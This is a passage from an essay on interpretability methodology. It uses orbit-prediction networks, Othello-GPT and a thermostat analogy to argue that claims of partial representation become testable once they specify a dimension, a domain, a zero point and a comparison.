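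The network's predictions fitted no stable law, whereas we might expect a network that partly represented Newton's law to produce something close to it, such as a force that falls off with distance a little too fast. The strange formulas needn't be inside the network, because a program that has to fit a formula to bad predictions will produce an odd one. But the result counts strongly against the claim that the network had come to rely on Newton's law even approximately.

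*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. The original network had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with unrelated activations for neighbouring bins, so it had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this imperfectly. A linear probe for the coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions the networks could see.

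| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With two positions, the activations matched Newton's forces almost perfectly. With a hundred, they matched the planet's elliptical orbit, as in Kepler's older description. The networks with more positions also made better long-range predictions, despite their lower scores for force.

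The score of 0.9 measures how easily a linear probe can extract the force from a network's activations, which does not establish that the network mostly represents the force. In these simulations the planet's position determines the force, and two successive positions determine the orbit, so every network received all the information about both. Some of the ease of extraction may come from the positions themselves, so a probe on the raw positions would provide a better baseline than an R² of 0. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes to identify what the networks had learned, so their figures show what information the activations contain, not whether the networks use it.

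### Making a partial claim testable

Someone might object that graded claims can't fail, since slight correlations are so common. Othello-GPT's activations probably carry a little information about whether a beginner would find the position confusing. If any information at all is enough, then Othello-GPT partly represents beginners' confusion, and every network partly represents almost everything. No experiment could refute such a claim, because a poor result would only show that the degree of representation was low.

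This is a fair objection to "the network partly represents X" as it stands. A claim about degree becomes testable if it specifies four things:

- The dimension, such as information, use, relations preserved or reach.
- The domain, meaning the inputs, layers and tasks to which the claim applies.
- The zero point, which is the score that we would expect without the representation.
- The comparison, which may be a perfect score, another layer or another network.

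For example, a researcher might claim that on random legal games, the middle layers of Othello-GPT carry more information about who owns each disc than a board without any turned discs, and more than the first layer does. This could turn out to be false in either respect. Suppose that the board without turned discs is right about 80 per cent of squares. A probe with an accuracy of 95 per cent has then covered

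(0.95 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.75,

or three quarters of the distance from the zero point to a perfect score. A probe with an accuracy of 78 per cent would be below zero, although 78 per cent sounds like a good partial result.

Some claims of this kind have failed. The orbit network did not treat planets in similar states alike when it learned new tasks. The carrying feature in Llama passed swap tests, but the model could add almost as well without it. Choosing the zero point still takes judgement, and a researcher who picks an easy one can make any network look good. But other researchers can see that choice and dispute it, which they can't do when the claim is only that a network "partly" represents something.

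A thermostat can have its scores on the same form. The target is whether the room is colder than the setting, and the domain is one house in winter. A perfect thermostat would be right all the time, but the zero point shouldn't be a coin toss. If the room is cold for three quarters of the night and one quarter of the day, a simple timer that ran the furnace all night and never by day would be right 75 per cent of the time. A faulty thermostat that was right 90 per cent of the time would therefore score

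(0.90 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.6.

| Dimension | Othello-GPT and the board | A working thermostat and whether the room is too cold |
|---|---|---|
| Information | High, especially about "mine" and "yours" | Perfect |
| Use | High, but lower late in the game | High: holding the contact open leaves the house cold |
| Relations preserved | Many among squares, fewer among whole boards | One, between colder and warmer |
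| Reach | New games of the same kind, but weak transfer to new tasks | Unusually warm nights and cold days, but no other task |

The thermostat scores higher than Othello-GPT on information because its target is so small. It would score lower if the target were the temperature itself. If the temperature could take any of 16 equally common values, half of them below the setting, identifying it would take 4 bits, and the contact would carry only 1 of them. One could call the contact a partial representation of the temperature, or a complete representation of whether the room is too cold.

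The form doesn't settle whether either description is right. A philosopher who thinks representation requires a biological function or perceptual constancy can accept every score in the thermostat's column and still deny that the thermostat represents anything.
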